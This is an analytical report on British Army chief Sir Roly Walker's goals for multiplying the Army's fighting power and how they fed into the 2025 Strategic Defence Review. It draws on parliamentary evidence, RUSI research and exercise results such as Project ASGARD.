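# General Sir Roly Walker and the British Army's part in the 2025 Strategic Defence Review

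## July 2024: the new Army chief's goal of doubling and tripling fighting power

General Sir Roland "Roly" Walker has been Chief of the General Staff (CGS), the professional head of the British Army, since 15 June 2024. On 23 July 2024, he told a conference in London that he wanted the Army to double its fighting power by 2027 and triple it by 2030. The new Labour government had just commissioned the Strategic Defence Review (SDR) that month. Lord Robertson, General Sir Richard Barrons and Dr Fiona Hill led the review from outside government, and it was published on 2 June 2025. The reviewers adopted much of the thinking behind Walker's goal and raised the multiplier to ten.

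Walker began his career in the Irish Guards and joined the Special Air Service, a special forces regiment, in 1997. He later commanded a Grenadier Guards battalion in Afghanistan, an armoured infantry brigade and, from 2018 to 2021, the UK's special forces. He then spent three years at the Ministry of Defence as the deputy chief responsible for military strategy and operations.

As CGS, Walker could set the Army a goal and had a good deal of say over how it thought, trained and organised itself. He had much less say over what it could afford, because ministers settle the budget and the size of the force. The Army also does not choose its major equipment alone. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, then Chief of the Defence Staff and Walker's superior, described the arrangement that began in April 2025. A committee of all the service chiefs states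 a military problem in broad terms, and a National Armaments Director goes to industry to find the answer.

### The Army Walker took over

In mid-2024 the Army had about 70,000 regular soldiers and was shrinking. Capita, which ran its recruiting, had met only 63% of its target for regular soldiers, the worst result in five years according to the chair in the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024).

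The Army had also given away much of its artillery. At the same hearing, the MP Michelle Scrogham said Britain had sent at least 60 AS-90 howitzers to Ukraine and bought 14 Archer guns from Sweden to fill the gap. Lieutenant General Sir Robert Magowan, who oversaw military capability at the Ministry of Defence, did not dispute the figures. He said the ministry had chosen to carry the risk in the British forces rather than leave it with the Ukrainians at the front. The permanent replacement, a gun mounted on the Boxer armoured vehicle, was still under negotiation in December 2024. Another MP, Jesse Norman, cited the National Audit Office's finding that Britain had given Ukraine £2.7 billion of equipment from existing stocks but had agreed only £1 billion of replenishment.

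New vehicles were on order, but few had arrived. In *Becoming the Porcupine*, the defence commentator Drummond (2024) listed 148 Challenger 3 tanks, 593 Ajax reconnaissance vehicles and 623 Boxers in the Army's plans. As late as April 2025, Andy Start, the acting National Armaments Director, put the Ajax fleet at about 100 and said the first Challenger 3s were only just appearing.

### The speech and its mechanism

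Walker defined fighting power in a speech at the Land Warfare Conference of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. According to the transcript in the British Army's *‘Pulling the Future into the Present’, RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2024* (2024), it combines winning ideas, the moral will to fight, and the physical capability in soldiers' hands. He said that with enough of it, any British land force should be able to destroy an enemy at least three times its size and "keep on doing that". He wanted to deter enemies by setting up an "unfair fight", one so lopsided that nobody would start it.

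The Army already had a programme to replace its main fighting systems, which Walker credited to his predecessor, but it would take "more time than I think we have". If war came before the new systems arrived, the Army would fight with mostly old hardware, within the limits of old stockpiles. Walker therefore split the goal into two stages. The Army would double its fighting power by 2027 by adding new doctrine and software to existing equipment, which he called a hybrid system. The tripling, by 2030, would come when the new vehicles and guns reached the units.

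In this scheme, an "any/any network" joins old equipment to new software and can connect any sensor, from any service or ally, to any weapon. In the older arrangement, a reconnaissance unit tends to report up its own chain of command, and the guns assigned to that chain respond. On Walker's network, one unit's drone could pass a target to whichever launcher was best placed to hit it. He said the Army would sense twice as far, decide in half the time, and strike at twice the distance with half as many munitions.

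He called technology "fuelled by Artificial Intelligence" his "big, bold bet", mostly because he wanted the Army to adapt faster. He reckoned that twenty years could pass between the Army's thinkers working out a new way to fight and its trainers teaching it. He wanted to cut that to twenty weeks, and to twenty minutes for urgent changes in combat. Commercial technology firms already worked closer to that pace and had private capital behind them, so he appealed to venture investors as well as arms manufacturers. He also argued that on a battlefield where drones see nearly everything, an enemy understands a new tactic by the end of the second encounter and defeats it in the third. Commanders would therefore need technicians beside them, constantly altering the system.

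The plan was a bet, since the network did not exist. Drummond pointed out that the Army's Bowman radio and data system was close to obsolete, and that in 2023 the ministry had cancelled the contract meant to open it up to other suppliers' software. He agreed with Walker about the importance of networks, and wanted replacing Bowman to be the Army's first priority. But he was less enthusiastic about new technology in general, and warned against taking money from existing projects to fund unproven technology.

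Ukraine was Walker's evidence that a hybrid force could work. Its soldiers had sunk ships from the land and driven the Russian fleet back to port, kept the Russian air force at a distance, and halted the advance on Kyiv with barely trained civilians among the defenders. They were now combining cheap, expendable sensors and weapons with clever software, some of it written by British programmers. How far the example applies to Britain is debatable. Radakin told the Public Accounts Committee that much of the fighting in Ukraine, a grinding artillery war with little air power, was not how Britain and its allies would fight.

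### Four ratios and one multiplier

None of Walker's four ratios measures fighting power, and there is no obvious way to combine them into a measure that does. Multiplying them gives an Army sixteen times better, while averaging them gives one twice as good. The ratios cover distance, time and rounds, and they depend on one another. Seeing twice as far is little use if the guns cannot reach what the drones find, so the gains in sensing and range are largely a single gain. The benefit of halving decision time depends on how much of the total time the decision takes. If a strike takes thirty minutes from detection to impact and the decision takes ten of them, halving the decision time saves five minutes.

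To destroy the same targets with half the munitions, each round must be twice as likely to succeed, which is possible for a gun that usually misses. Nick Reynolds and Jack Watling, land warfare researchers at RUSI, give a hypothetical example in which an Apache helicopter carries eight missiles, each with a 0.75 chance of a kill, and so can expect six kills per sortie. No network could double that chance, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

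An operation that one of the pair observed in September 2025 complicates the count further. The Ukrainians wanted to destroy three hardened targets, each needing six guided rockets. Russian air defences would have let through only about 30% of the rockets, so an attack with rockets alone would have needed about 60. Instead, the Ukrainians first sent 118 drones to keep the defences busy, then fired 18 rockets, all of which hit. The attack used fewer rockets, but 136 drones and rockets in total. At the prices the researchers give, it cost roughly a third as much as using rockets alone. The drones could not have done the job by themselves because they were too slow and carried too little explosive to damage the targets.

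More fundamentally, all four ratios describe only the British side. In *Measuring Lethality*, Reynolds and Watling (2026) define lethality as the rate at which a force damages its opponent relative to the rate at which it takes casualties. Lethality therefore depends on the opponent and changes when the opponent adapts. Fighting power is the wider term. In British doctrine, combat power is its physical part, and Reynolds and Watling treat lethality as what combat power does to the enemy. The 2025 review used "lethality" more loosely, to mean combat power itself. Walker's ratios concern the physical part of fighting power and have little to do with ideas or will, but he, ministers and journalists have used "fighting power" and "lethality" interchangeably.

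Tripling fighting power also equates to beating three times the numbers only if a gain in quality is worth as much as an equal gain in quantity. In the best-known mathematical model of attrition, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, quantity can count for more. Where every unit on each side can aim at any unit on the other, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so an army outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as effective just to draw. Reynolds and Watling regard Lanchester's equations as elegant but of very little use in predicting real battles, so nine is no better a target than three. According to a rougher guide, a US Army planning table they reproduce, a defender in prepared positions can already face three times its own number. Walker was asking the Army to do more than that, by destroying such a force and then the next one.

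Reynolds and Watling would drop the single multiplier and track four things separately: the share of British weapons that outmatch the Russian systems they are meant to fight, the damage a unit could do if it used its weapons perfectly, how long it can keep that up, and what the damage costs. They still think Walker's logic is sound and say the Army has made progress with it. But they propose a more specific test than a tripling, which is whether the forces Britain can deploy are lethal enough to defeat the Russian forces that NATO's plans expect them to meet.

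### Troop numbers and stockpiles

Walker told the conference that the Army had struggled to shake off a "big Army" mindset, in which "raw troop numbers alone determine fighting power". He said Britain had a medium-sized army and should build on that by integrating it more closely into a joint force with the other services and NATO. The press focused on this point, and *Head of the Army vows to improve ‘lethality’ without increasing troop numbers* (Lithgow, 2024) opened with the promise of a deadlier force that needed no more soldiers.

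Walker's claim is hard to fault as he worded it, with "alone". Reynolds and Watling find only a very limited historical relationship between the size of a force and the outcome of its battles. Size does give an army staying power. A larger army can survive a defeat, rotate tired units out of the line, and meet two commitments at once. Russia has shown in Ukraine that it will rebuild its ground forces after defeats and fight on through another season, so a British force that wins its first engagement convincingly may still run out of people while the enemy can keep fighting. Drummond, who otherwise welcomed the goal, thought that the Army needed at least 83,000 regulars and ideally 90,000, in part so that it could deploy without calling on the Reserve. He conceded that this might not be affordable before 2027. The government has since moved some way in his direction. In *Army*, a written answer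 to Parliament, Sandher-Jones (2025) restated a commitment to at least 76,000 full-time soldiers in the next Parliament.

The argument about stockpiles is the more damaging one for the first half of Walker's plan, doubling fighting power. Better targeting makes each shell more effective but doesn't increase the number of shells. Reynolds and Watling describe how, on a tight budget, the Army could invest in networks that make its old guns more effective for a few years, then see lethality fall again as the guns wear out with too little in reserve. Walker's timetable avoids that only if the new equipment arrives roughly when he said it would.

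### What ministers and Radakin told Parliament

Drummond complained within weeks that the conference had offered little substance on how the Army would re-equip or reorganise. He thought this was because everyone was waiting for the coming review. Walker had said he would describe his proposed force structure to the reviewers if they asked.

MPs spent the following year trying to find out how firm the goal was. The UK Defence Journal's *UK reaffirms plan to double lethality of British Army* identifies the Conservative Mark Francois as the MP who asked whether the ministry had taken steps towards it. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied on 5 November 2024 that Walker was working hard to fulfil the ambition and that the Army was pursuing it "in tandem with the ongoing Strategic Defence Review" (Pollard 2024, *Army*). Asked whether it was a formal departmental target, Pollard avoided the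 question, answering in December that ministers fully supported the CGS's "ambition" (Pollard 2024, *Army*). By the end of January he was calling it "a principle to guide Army modernisation", with no tie to particular programmes or purchases (Pollard 2025, *Army*).

When the Defence Committee pressed officials in December 2024 for a yes or no on whether the Army could double its fighting power by 2027, Magowan said that doing so was "a choice", meaning that it depended on whether the government put lethality first. Start thought it was technically possible, though not easy in the time, and left the question of funding to the review.

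At the Public Accounts Committee on 28 April 2025, the chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked Radakin whether doubling fighting power in two years was practical, when it seemed to require, among other things, upgraded tanks, a new artillery system, a new long-range missile and a new battlefield communications system. Radakin said yes. He then said that, "to be super-honest", the target was partly "a reflection of how low the lethality is at the moment". He also cited the opportunities in drone technology and the lessons of Ukraine, as Walker had.

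Radakin's admission makes the starting point matter a great deal, because doubling a small quantity is easier than doubling a large one and adds less. Walker had not given a starting point. In June 2025, when an MP asked how the ministry would measure the review's larger target, the procurement minister Eagle (2025), in *Defence*, pointed to internal models, classified simulations, and exercises in which the time from detecting a target to firing on it had fallen. A month later, Pollard (2025), in *Army*, answered a direct question about the baseline by referring the questioner back to Eagle's answer, which contains no figure.

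## July 2024 to June 2025: what the review took from the Army and what it added

The larger target came from three outsiders, whereas British governments had normally written their own defence reviews. Lord Robertson had run the 1998 review as Defence Secretary, before becoming Secretary General of NATO, and remembered it as an exercise in trade-offs inside the ministry. General Sir Richard Barrons had headed Joint Forces Command and left the forces eight years before. Dr Fiona Hill, a foreign policy specialist, had advised in the White House. In December 2024 Robertson told the Defence Committee that the three of them did "not have to seek consensus", so a service chief could argue against a conclusion but could not block it.

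The reviewers had less freedom over money. Their terms of reference required a plan the country could afford on a path to spending 2.5% of GDP on defence. In February 2025 the government set 2027 as the date for reaching 2.5% and added an ambition of 3% in the next Parliament, and they costed their final recommendations against those figures.

### How the Army's views reached the reviewers

The appendix to the UK government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) divides the work into three phases. From July to September 2024, the reviewers took public evidence and put propositions about defence to the ministry for its response. Some 1,700 individuals and organisations sent in more than 8,000 responses, about 800 of them from the ministry, the forces and veterans. Software sorted the responses, though Robertson said the reviewers had themselves read everything the ministry submitted.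 In October and November, 27 panels of outside experts and officers tested the ministry's answers. The reviewers began drafting in December, produced a first draft on the 20th and handed over the final version on 10 March 2025, almost three months before it was published.

The Army had several ways to put its views to the reviewers. They worked inside the ministry, with a secretariat of about 20 that included military staff. The Defence Secretary, John Healey, counted nearly 50 meetings between the reviewers and senior military figures. Robertson told the Defence Committee in June 2025 that there had been "something like 69" with the chiefs of staff. Walker was one of those chiefs, but neither Healey nor Robertson said how many of the meetings he attended or what he argued for.

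The appendix also names the people who sat on the panels, but not which panel each person joined. Most of the generals listed had retired, but Major General Alex Turner, Walker's director of futures, was still serving. Turner's team was turning the Army's new fighting doctrine into field manuals. The list also includes the RUSI researchers Nick Reynolds and Jack Watling. Walker is not listed, and the appendix records no submission under his name. His absence from the panels means little, because their job was to challenge the department's answers, and he was responsible for the Army's.

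Barrons came closest to describing Walker's own contribution, crediting him with the design of the Army's corps for NATO. He told the same June hearing that the corps would be the most transformative development in European land forces, "based on the CGS' prescription". But he also shared credit with the whole department, complaining that the discussion had underplayed the work of the ministry and the forces: "They are their ideas as much as they are our ideas."

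### Walker's offer and the land chapter

Walker planned to describe to the reviewers a force structure made up of three kinds of force and two commands, which he called a "three plus two offer" in the July 2024 speech that the British Army published.

Advance forces would be in place before a crisis began, in Estonia, Poland and wherever special operations troops worked with partners. They would be small, and their main purpose would be to make other countries' larger forces more lethal. Reaction forces would need to arrive quickly enough to contain a crisis. Response forces would provide the mass for a major war through the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps (ARRC), the British-led NATO headquarters. One of the two commands would run land operations. The other, the existing Standing Joint Command at Aldershot, would be responsible for resilience at home and could also take on "national defence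 and regeneration".

Chapter 7.3 of the review, on the land domain, gives the Army the task of providing "Advanced, Reaction, and Response forces", with "resilience and regeneration operations in the UK" beneath them. The three categories and their order are Walker's, as is the term "regeneration". The review kept the ARRC and Standing Joint Command as the two main headquarters. The chapter omits Walker's separate land command, and the Army has since retired the Field Army headquarters that would have supplied it.

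Other resemblances are looser. Walker wanted technicians working beside commanders, and the reviewers proposed a group of "Digital Warfighters" to deploy alongside conventional troops. They also proposed an advisory group that included venture capital and private equity investors, after Walker had appealed to venture capital. He thought judging an army by troop numbers alone was out of date, and they called simple counts of people and platforms "outdated and inadequate". They endorsed Recce-Strike, the Army's model of linking reconnaissance directly to long-range weapons, and devoted a text box to Project ASGARD, the programme that puts it into practice. Barrons had already cited ASGARD to MPs in December 2024 as evidence that the forces were learning from the war in Ukraine.

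These resemblances are weaker evidence of Walker's influence than the three force types are, because the ideas had been around for years. Barrons told MPs that he had launched a concept called Warfare in the Information Age in 2015 and that the ministry's later work contained echoes of it, so the Army may have been giving him a developed version of his own idea. In RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* (2025), Matthew Savill, the institute's director of military sciences, traced the vision back further, to the Network Enabled Capability that Britain pursued in the 2000s. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare* treats it as a rediscovery of the "Revolution in Military Affairs", an older thesis that information technology would transform war. The Navy and the RAF also had their own digital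 targeting projects. Many people in British defence could therefore have proposed connecting every sensor to every weapon, but far fewer would have divided the Army into advance, reaction and response forces, as Walker had done in public at the start of the review.

### The five recommendations for the Army

Recommendations 41 to 45 concern the Army directly. The first is to modernise the ARRC headquarters and two divisions that Britain offers NATO as one of the alliance's two strategic reserve corps; France provides the other. *The SDR and the British Army* (European Security & Defence, 2025) identifies the two divisions as the 3rd, which is armoured, and the 1st, which is mostly light infantry. The reviewers specified that one division should have a deployable headquarters, three brigades with armoured and mechanised troops, and a support brigade, but left the composition of the other open.

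Recommendation 42 tells the Army to speed up Recce-Strike and to seek a tenfold increase in lethality.

Recommendation 43 sets a minimum of 100,000 soldiers, of whom 73,000 should be regulars, which leaves 27,000 reservists. The minimum for regulars was somewhat above the strength Walker had inherited. The reviewers favoured a small increase in regulars and a 20% increase in the active reserve, both "when funding allows". They also wanted the Army to restore contact with its strategic reserve, the former soldiers it can recall. Barrons later told peers that nobody knew where the recent leavers were. In the UK government's *Strategic Defence Review oral statement*, Healey gave a higher figure of 76,000 full-time soldiers. Neither he nor the reviewers treated Walker's case for a medium-sized army as a reason to shrink the Army.

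Under recommendation 44, Standing Joint Command would command all military support to national resilience, answering to the new Military Strategic Headquarters. Recommendation 45 would make 16 Air Assault Brigade the lead for responding to sudden crises around the world and limit parachuting to specialists and a single battalion group.

None of the five Army recommendations has a deadline, so Robertson was wrong when he told MPs that every recommendation in the review came with a timeline. Barrons told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee in July 2025 that the reviewers might have wanted more deadlines in some cases, but that the government "shied away" because each one had a cost (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025).

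### The digital targeting web

The reviewers wanted the targeting web delivered in 2027, with a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that works, in 2026. In his foreword, Healey promised more than £1 billion for the web.

The web would connect sensors, "deciders" and weapons, which the military calls "effectors". In the review's example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a target and sends its data to a pool shared by all the services. A decider, helped by AI, then chooses how to respond and which weapon to use. The weapon might be an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation that disables the target without an explosion. If the F-35 is busy or too far away, the decider can send the drone. Commanders would be able to act faster and would no longer be limited to the weapons of one service.

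The reviewers did not define "decider". Their box on ASGARD describes AI as giving "machine-speed decision support", which suggests that a person decides with AI's help. But their introduction refers to "military systems making decisions at machine-speed", which suggests that the systems themselves decide. How much time the web saves and who is responsible for a strike both depend a good deal on which they meant.

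The web is a larger version of Walker's "any/any network", which he had proposed as part of the Army's modernisation. The Strategic Defence Review made it a project for the whole of defence. The Military Strategic Headquarters would set the requirements, and the ministry's chief information officer would set the technical standards. ASGARD would connect to the web. The Army's own network was one of the weakest parts of Walker's plan, so a common system could help him considerably. It also made him dependent on a timetable he did not control, because the web is due in 2027, the year by which he aims to double fighting power.

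The reviewers also chose a single concrete mission because they thought it would force the ministry to fix three problems that had hurt its digital plans: the loss of central funding, inconsistent standards and a shortage of skilled people. The web needs a secure cloud for secret data, for instance, which the ministry had yet to finish. Barrons told the Lords committee that the reviewers had used the "quite sporty" timeline to force action, knowing that the technology already existed. The components may have existed, but the ministry was then taking an average of six and a half years to award a contract worth more than £20 million. A year after the review was published, Barrons said in BFBS Forces News' *Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative* that officials believed they were about halfway to the first stage.

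### Where the tenfold target came from

The Strategic Defence Review calls the Army's new model "progressive", then says the Army "must be bolder" and gives the tenfold target in the next sentence. It appears to have adopted Walker's method but set a more ambitious goal.

Walker gave the same account in his 2026 speech to the Land Warfare Conference, published as the British Army's *Chief of the General Staff* (2026). He recalled his own goal of doubling and tripling fighting power and said that the review had "raised the bar". "They wanted 10x of fighting power" by 2035, he said, and the Army had accepted that mandate in full. Barrons had told MPs in June 2025 that Walker regarded the figure as "a bit of a stretch target", which suggests that Walker had not proposed it himself. He or his staff could still have suggested it in one of the many meetings, and the reviewers' public evidence does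 not settle the question. It seems fairest to credit the reviewers with the figure and the Army with most of the means of reaching it.

The wording of the Army's lethality target quickly became more definite. Recommendation 42 describes the Army as "seeking" a tenfold increase in lethality. Healey writes in his foreword to the same document that the government "will create" an Army ten times more lethal. A month later, Pollard answered an MP's question about when Recce-Strike would come into effect by saying that the Army "will become ten times more lethal".

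Barrons explained the number when the MP Fred Thomas asked him what lethality was. He said that in ten years an infantry company of about 100 people should see much further and direct much more fire, both from its own weapons and from those it can call on. It should be able to destroy ten times as much of the enemy in a given time as it can today. He added that this was more "an attitude and an approach to technology" than an equation, and that "we will know it when we see it".

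That measure is clearer than anything in the review, but it has problems. A company's score includes fire from other units' weapons. If ten companies can call on the same rocket battery, each looks much more lethal, but the battery can fire only a limited number of rockets an hour. Like Walker's ratios, the measure ignores the company's own losses and how long it can keep fighting. In evidence to MPs, quoted in the UK Defence Journal's *Questions raised over Army plan to double fighting power*, Magowan had spoken of the need for "the lethality and the resilience to stay in the fight". Barrons also expected every first-rate army to make the same gain in lethality. If Russia's does, a British company that destroys ten times as much may also take losses ten times as fast.

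### The arithmetic

If Walker and the reviewers were measuring the same thing, the annual growth needed at each stage can be calculated as a compound rate, with the Army of mid-2024 set at 1. Going from 3 to 10 in five years, for example, requires growth of about 27% a year.

| Period | Fighting power | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2027 | 1 to 2 | 26% |
| 2027 to 2030 | 2 to 3 | 14% |
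| 2030 to 2035 | 3 to 10 | 27% |

Walker's two stages together amount to an average improvement of 20% a year. The reviewers' target would require the Army to improve faster than that for five more years, after it had already made the easier gains from connecting up old equipment. The growth rate would also be lowest in the late 2020s, when Walker expected the new vehicles and guns, and would then almost double. That could happen if drones and software improve much faster than armoured vehicles, as the reviewers evidently believed. But they gave no intermediate figure, so nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether the Army is on course for the tenfold target.

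Walker and the reviewers used different starting points. Walker started from the Army as it stood in 2024, while the reviewers measured "against a conventional armoured brigade model". They used that phrase in recommendation 42 and in a footnote but explained it in neither. It could mean a brigade at full strength with all its artillery, which the Army of 2024 could not easily have put in the field. If, for illustration, a real brigade that year had 70% of the model's lethality, ten times the model would be about fourteen times the real brigade, and the growth needed after 2030 would rise from 27% to 37% a year. If the model were weaker than the real brigade, less growth would be needed.

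The reviewers' measure also applies to a single brigade, whereas Walker was talking about a whole army. An army could make each brigade ten times more lethal but field fewer brigades, and the measure would not reflect the loss.

### The criticism and the official answers

Savill, who had sat on the review's panels, welcomed much of the result but cited the tenfold target as an example of its vagueness. He asked what the increase meant, when it was due and how it fitted with Walker's existing goal. Without firm benchmarks, he argued, the ministry could call almost any noticeable change transformational, or rename existing projects. He slightly misremembered Walker's goal as doubling by 2027 and doubling again by 2030, when it was to reach double and then triple the original level, but this does not affect his objection.

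Barrons said that every review in his working life had failed, generally within two years, partly because the world turned out differently. The reviewers therefore refused to lay down a fixed force for a fixed date. This is a good argument against specifying how many tanks the Army should own in 2035, but a poor one against specifying what a brigade should be able to do, against which enemy and for how long, since the Army could meet that test with whatever equipment then worked best.

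The UK government's *British Army to increase lethality over the next decade* promised the tenfold increase "over the next ten years", which agrees with Walker's 2035. The ministry has said less about how it will measure the increase. The review's third recommendation asked it to "establish and track metrics" for the lethality of the armed forces. Eagle's answer of June 2025 gave no figure. When lethality came up again in April 2026, Pollard (2026), in *Armed Forces*, reported "significant improvements" since the review and cited the delivery of more than 8,000 uncrewed systems since July 2024. That figure is a count of equipment and covers a period that began almost a year before the review was published.

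## June 2025 to June 2026: drones, AI targeting and the Army's reported results

Two weeks after the review, Walker told RUSI's 2025 Land Warfare Conference that he fully supported its analysis and recommendations, and explained in more detail than the year before where the extra lethality would come from. Walker (2025), in *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025*, estimated that nearly 100% of the Army's lethality then came from crewed machines such as tanks, attack helicopters and self-propelled guns. These take months to build, and their crews take years to train. A £1,000 drone, flown by someone with a few days' training, could destroy a £20 million tank and kill the four experienced soldiers inside. He said that if the Army fought only from crewed machines, "I reckon we lose", however good the targeting web was.

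Walker proposed surrounding the crewed machines, which would form a "survivable" core, with two further layers. The inner layer would consist of "attritable" systems, meaning uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that the Army hopes to use again but is prepared to lose. These would carry sensors and launch munitions. The outer layer would consist of "consumable" systems, which are cheap and single-use. They include one-way effectors, which are drones that destroy themselves when they hit their targets. Walker wanted 20% of the Army's lethality to come from the core and 40% from each of the other two layers.

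He still wanted good armoured vehicles. He argued that soldiers have to seize and hold ground, and that their vehicles need armour just as soldiers on foot need body armour. In a speech published as the British Army's *International Armoured Vehicle Conference 2026* (2026), he added that most soldiers would drive to battle and fight from their vehicles. He worried that excitement about drones would distract the Army from getting those vehicles into service.

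### Two versions of 20-40-40

The review applied the same percentages to platforms, whereas Walker used them to divide up lethality. *UK Chief of General Staff pitches British Army Growth through Transformation* (Fiorenza, 2025) describes the review as expecting a mix of 20% crewed, 40% reusable and 40% consumable platforms. Walker denied that he wanted a fifth as many crewed vehicles. He wanted each one to be "five times more lethal, survivable and sustainable".

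The Army may already have passed the test if it is based on the number of machines. By June 2026 it had received 10,000 small drones. It plans to have about 1,360 Challenger 3s, Ajaxes and Boxers, which would make up only about 12% of the combined total even if all of them had arrived. These figures exclude helicopters and older vehicles. But the number of machines is a poor measure of lethality, because a drone that carries only a camera can't destroy anything by itself.

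Walker's version is harder to meet, and he did not spell out its consequences. The table shows how much lethality each layer would have to supply at different totals if the shares were 20-40-40. The Army's lethality today is counted as 1, and all of it is assumed to come from crewed machines.

| Total lethality | Crewed | Attritable | Consumable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times today's | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
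| 5 times today's | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times today's | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If the crewed layer stays as lethal as it is now and supplies a fifth of the Army's total lethality, that total must be five times today's. When Walker spoke of making each crewed vehicle five times more lethal, he probably meant the vehicle and the drones around it together. If he meant the vehicle alone, the whole Army would become 25 times more lethal, which nobody has proposed.

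The review's tenfold target therefore requires the crewed layer to double its own lethality, as well as a vast amount of new uncrewed lethality. If the Army only tripled its lethality by 2030, its crewed machines would have to become less lethal than they are now to reach 20-40-40, because at their present lethality they would still supply a third of the total. The mix fits the review's target for 2035 much better than it fits Walker's own for 2030.

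Progress with the crewed layer has been slow. In January 2026 Walker expected 18 Challenger 3s in 2027 and the first new howitzers in 2029. Ajax was under investigation after problems on an exercise. The upgraded rocket launchers were more promising. Walker had said their range would double from 80 to 160 km.

### The helicopter example

Walker compared two ways of spending the same money to strengthen a pair of attack helicopters. The pair carries 16 "stowed kills", the number of targets it could destroy if every weapon worked, and fires from 16 km away. Buying two more helicopters would raise the total to 32 at the same distance. Adding reusable "mule" drones that carry single-use weapons would, he said, give the original pair more than 200 stowed kills from over 50 km.

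The helicopters would still supply 16 of those 200, or 8%, so this force would depend far more on drones than 20-40-40 suggests. The drones account for about 184 kills, against 16 for the extra helicopters. Even if only one drone in ten succeeded and every helicopter missile hit, the drones would still destroy more.

But the comparison covers a single mission. Helicopters can rearm and fly again, whereas the Army has to replace one-way effectors after each use. Two extra helicopters that survived a dozen sorties would add 192 kills, but would need 192 missiles. Walker's case is therefore strongest where helicopters would not survive long, a reasonable fear after Ukraine. It is weaker against hardened targets, which small warheads may not damage. He called it a hypothesis and hoped to test a prototype on a NATO exercise in 2027. In the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026),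 the government has since promised up to 24 armed drones to work alongside the Apache by 2030.

### Project ASGARD, from decision to exercise

Walker cited ASGARD as evidence that the Army could build such a force quickly. By his account, the Army discussed the idea in July 2024 and decided to go ahead in August. Healey announced it in October, companies were under contract by January 2025, and soldiers used it in Estonia in May. Fiorenza writes in *British Army identifies land forces imperatives* that the tests took place during Exercise Hedgehog, which ran from 9 to 24 May. Nine months from decision to field trial is very fast by the ministry's standards.

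Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, describes how the system works in *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025), drawing on press reports and an Army account. A drone, a radar or a soldier spots something. Helsing's Altra software identifies the target and records its distinguishing features. Anduril's Lattice software connects the units through a mesh network, in which messages can travel by several routes. A system called PRIISM then handles the legal review, estimates the likely harm to civilians and their property, and matches a weapon to the target. A person approves the strike. The weapon might be Helsing's HX-2 attack drone or the DART 250, a jet-powered, single-use weapon with a range of 250 km. A separate data system serves infantry companies and smaller units on foot.

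Walker said ASGARD had enabled 4 Brigade, which provides Britain's forces in Estonia, to act ten times faster and ten times further than the year before. The Army says the DART 250 has only three times the reach of existing British rockets, so "ten times further" must be a comparison with something shorter-ranged, presumably the brigade's guns. He also said the project was turning the British force in Estonia from a "strategic tripwire" into one that could stop an invasion. He did not say how many weapons the force had, and its ability to stop an invasion would depend on that.

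Walker's best-known figures from 2025 come from Project Convergence, a US-led series of experiments in which the ARRC headquarters combined three software applications on a secret network. The time to engage a target fell from 16 minutes to four. Over repeated missions, the headquarters could kill ten times as many targets in a day, which Walker attributed to the lighter mental load on its staff between missions. He took this as a sign that the review's tenfold ambition was possible, and said the Army was "on track…for now" to double its fighting power by 2027.

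### The January 2026 question and Project AKSA

By the following January, Walker was asking his commanders and industry what they would be doing differently if they knew that British land forces would be in large-scale combat in 2027, and why they weren't already doing it. He called this a "pre-mortem" question, which asks people to imagine a future disaster and work backwards. "We can't wait for the perfect army of 2035," he told the armoured vehicle conference.

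Five priorities followed. The Army would organise itself according to NATO's war plans and make the ARRC ready for the missions in them. It would shift hard towards 20-40-40, concentrating on the attritable layer. It would also expand Task Force Rapstone, the team in Army headquarters that buys equipment quickly using methods from the supply effort for Ukraine, and spend far more through it each year.

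The brigades do much of this work through Project AKSA. Until recently, a brigade with a tactical problem usually had to wait for a central programme to solve it. Under AKSA, the Army pairs each brigade with several companies and gives it the freedom and resources to work on its most pressing problems. Soldiers try out equipment, suggest changes and receive the improved version, ideally within one financial year. In the speech the British Army published in June 2026, Walker said the effort had already delivered 10,000 small drones, 50 electronic warfare systems proven in Ukraine, and enough counter-drone equipment for a brigade. Some units exercising in Kenya in 2025 had switched off the simulated sensors and weapons because they had enough real ones, a result he admitted the Army had not planned to measure.

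The question is useful because it steers the Army towards equipment that soldiers can have within months. But an Army that prepares for 2027 will tend to buy what works today, and small drones become outdated quickly. AKSA's short cycle is meant to deal with that, provided the Army keeps paying for replacements.

### The June 2026 figures

ASGARD had by then moved from a brigade to a corps. In May 2026, the ARRC ran Exercise Arrcade Strike, a three-week command-post exercise in the Underground beneath Trafalgar Square, linked to troops on exercise in Estonia. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, reports that hundreds of soldiers took part and used the digital targeting web as part of ASGARD.

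Walker said he had been wrong to promise only a doubling of the Army's reach and speed, because the gains were much larger. He said a corps planning cycle that had taken 72 hours could now take one hour, and that a corps could deal with ten times the 24 targets a day it had managed before, "limited only by the munitions that are available".

That last remark matters more than the multiplier, because the headquarters can now process 240 targets a day but can destroy them only if it has enough munitions. At one munition per target, a corps working at that rate would use 7,200 in a month, and many targets would need more than one.

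### How much the figures prove

Faster engagement can matter a great deal against a target that moves. A rocket launcher that fires and moves off within ten minutes will escape an attack that takes 16 minutes to arrange, but not necessarily one that takes four. The same reduction makes very little difference against a bridge, and it matters less as the range grows. At 400 km/h, roughly the speed given for the DART 250, the drone would need more than half an hour to fly 250 km, so the four minutes cannot cover a whole attack at that distance.

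The Army itself reported all the headline results, which come from exercises, and Walker has used different starting points for them. In June 2025 he gave the old engagement time as 16 minutes. A month later, according to Drone Wars UK, he told journalists and companies that before ASGARD the targeting process "might take hours or even days". Both may be true of different headquarters and different kinds of strike, but they imply very different improvements. The tenfold rise in daily targets also appears in both years' speeches and could be the same gain reported twice. A second tenfold gain on top of the first would make the headquarters a hundred times faster, which Walker has never suggested.

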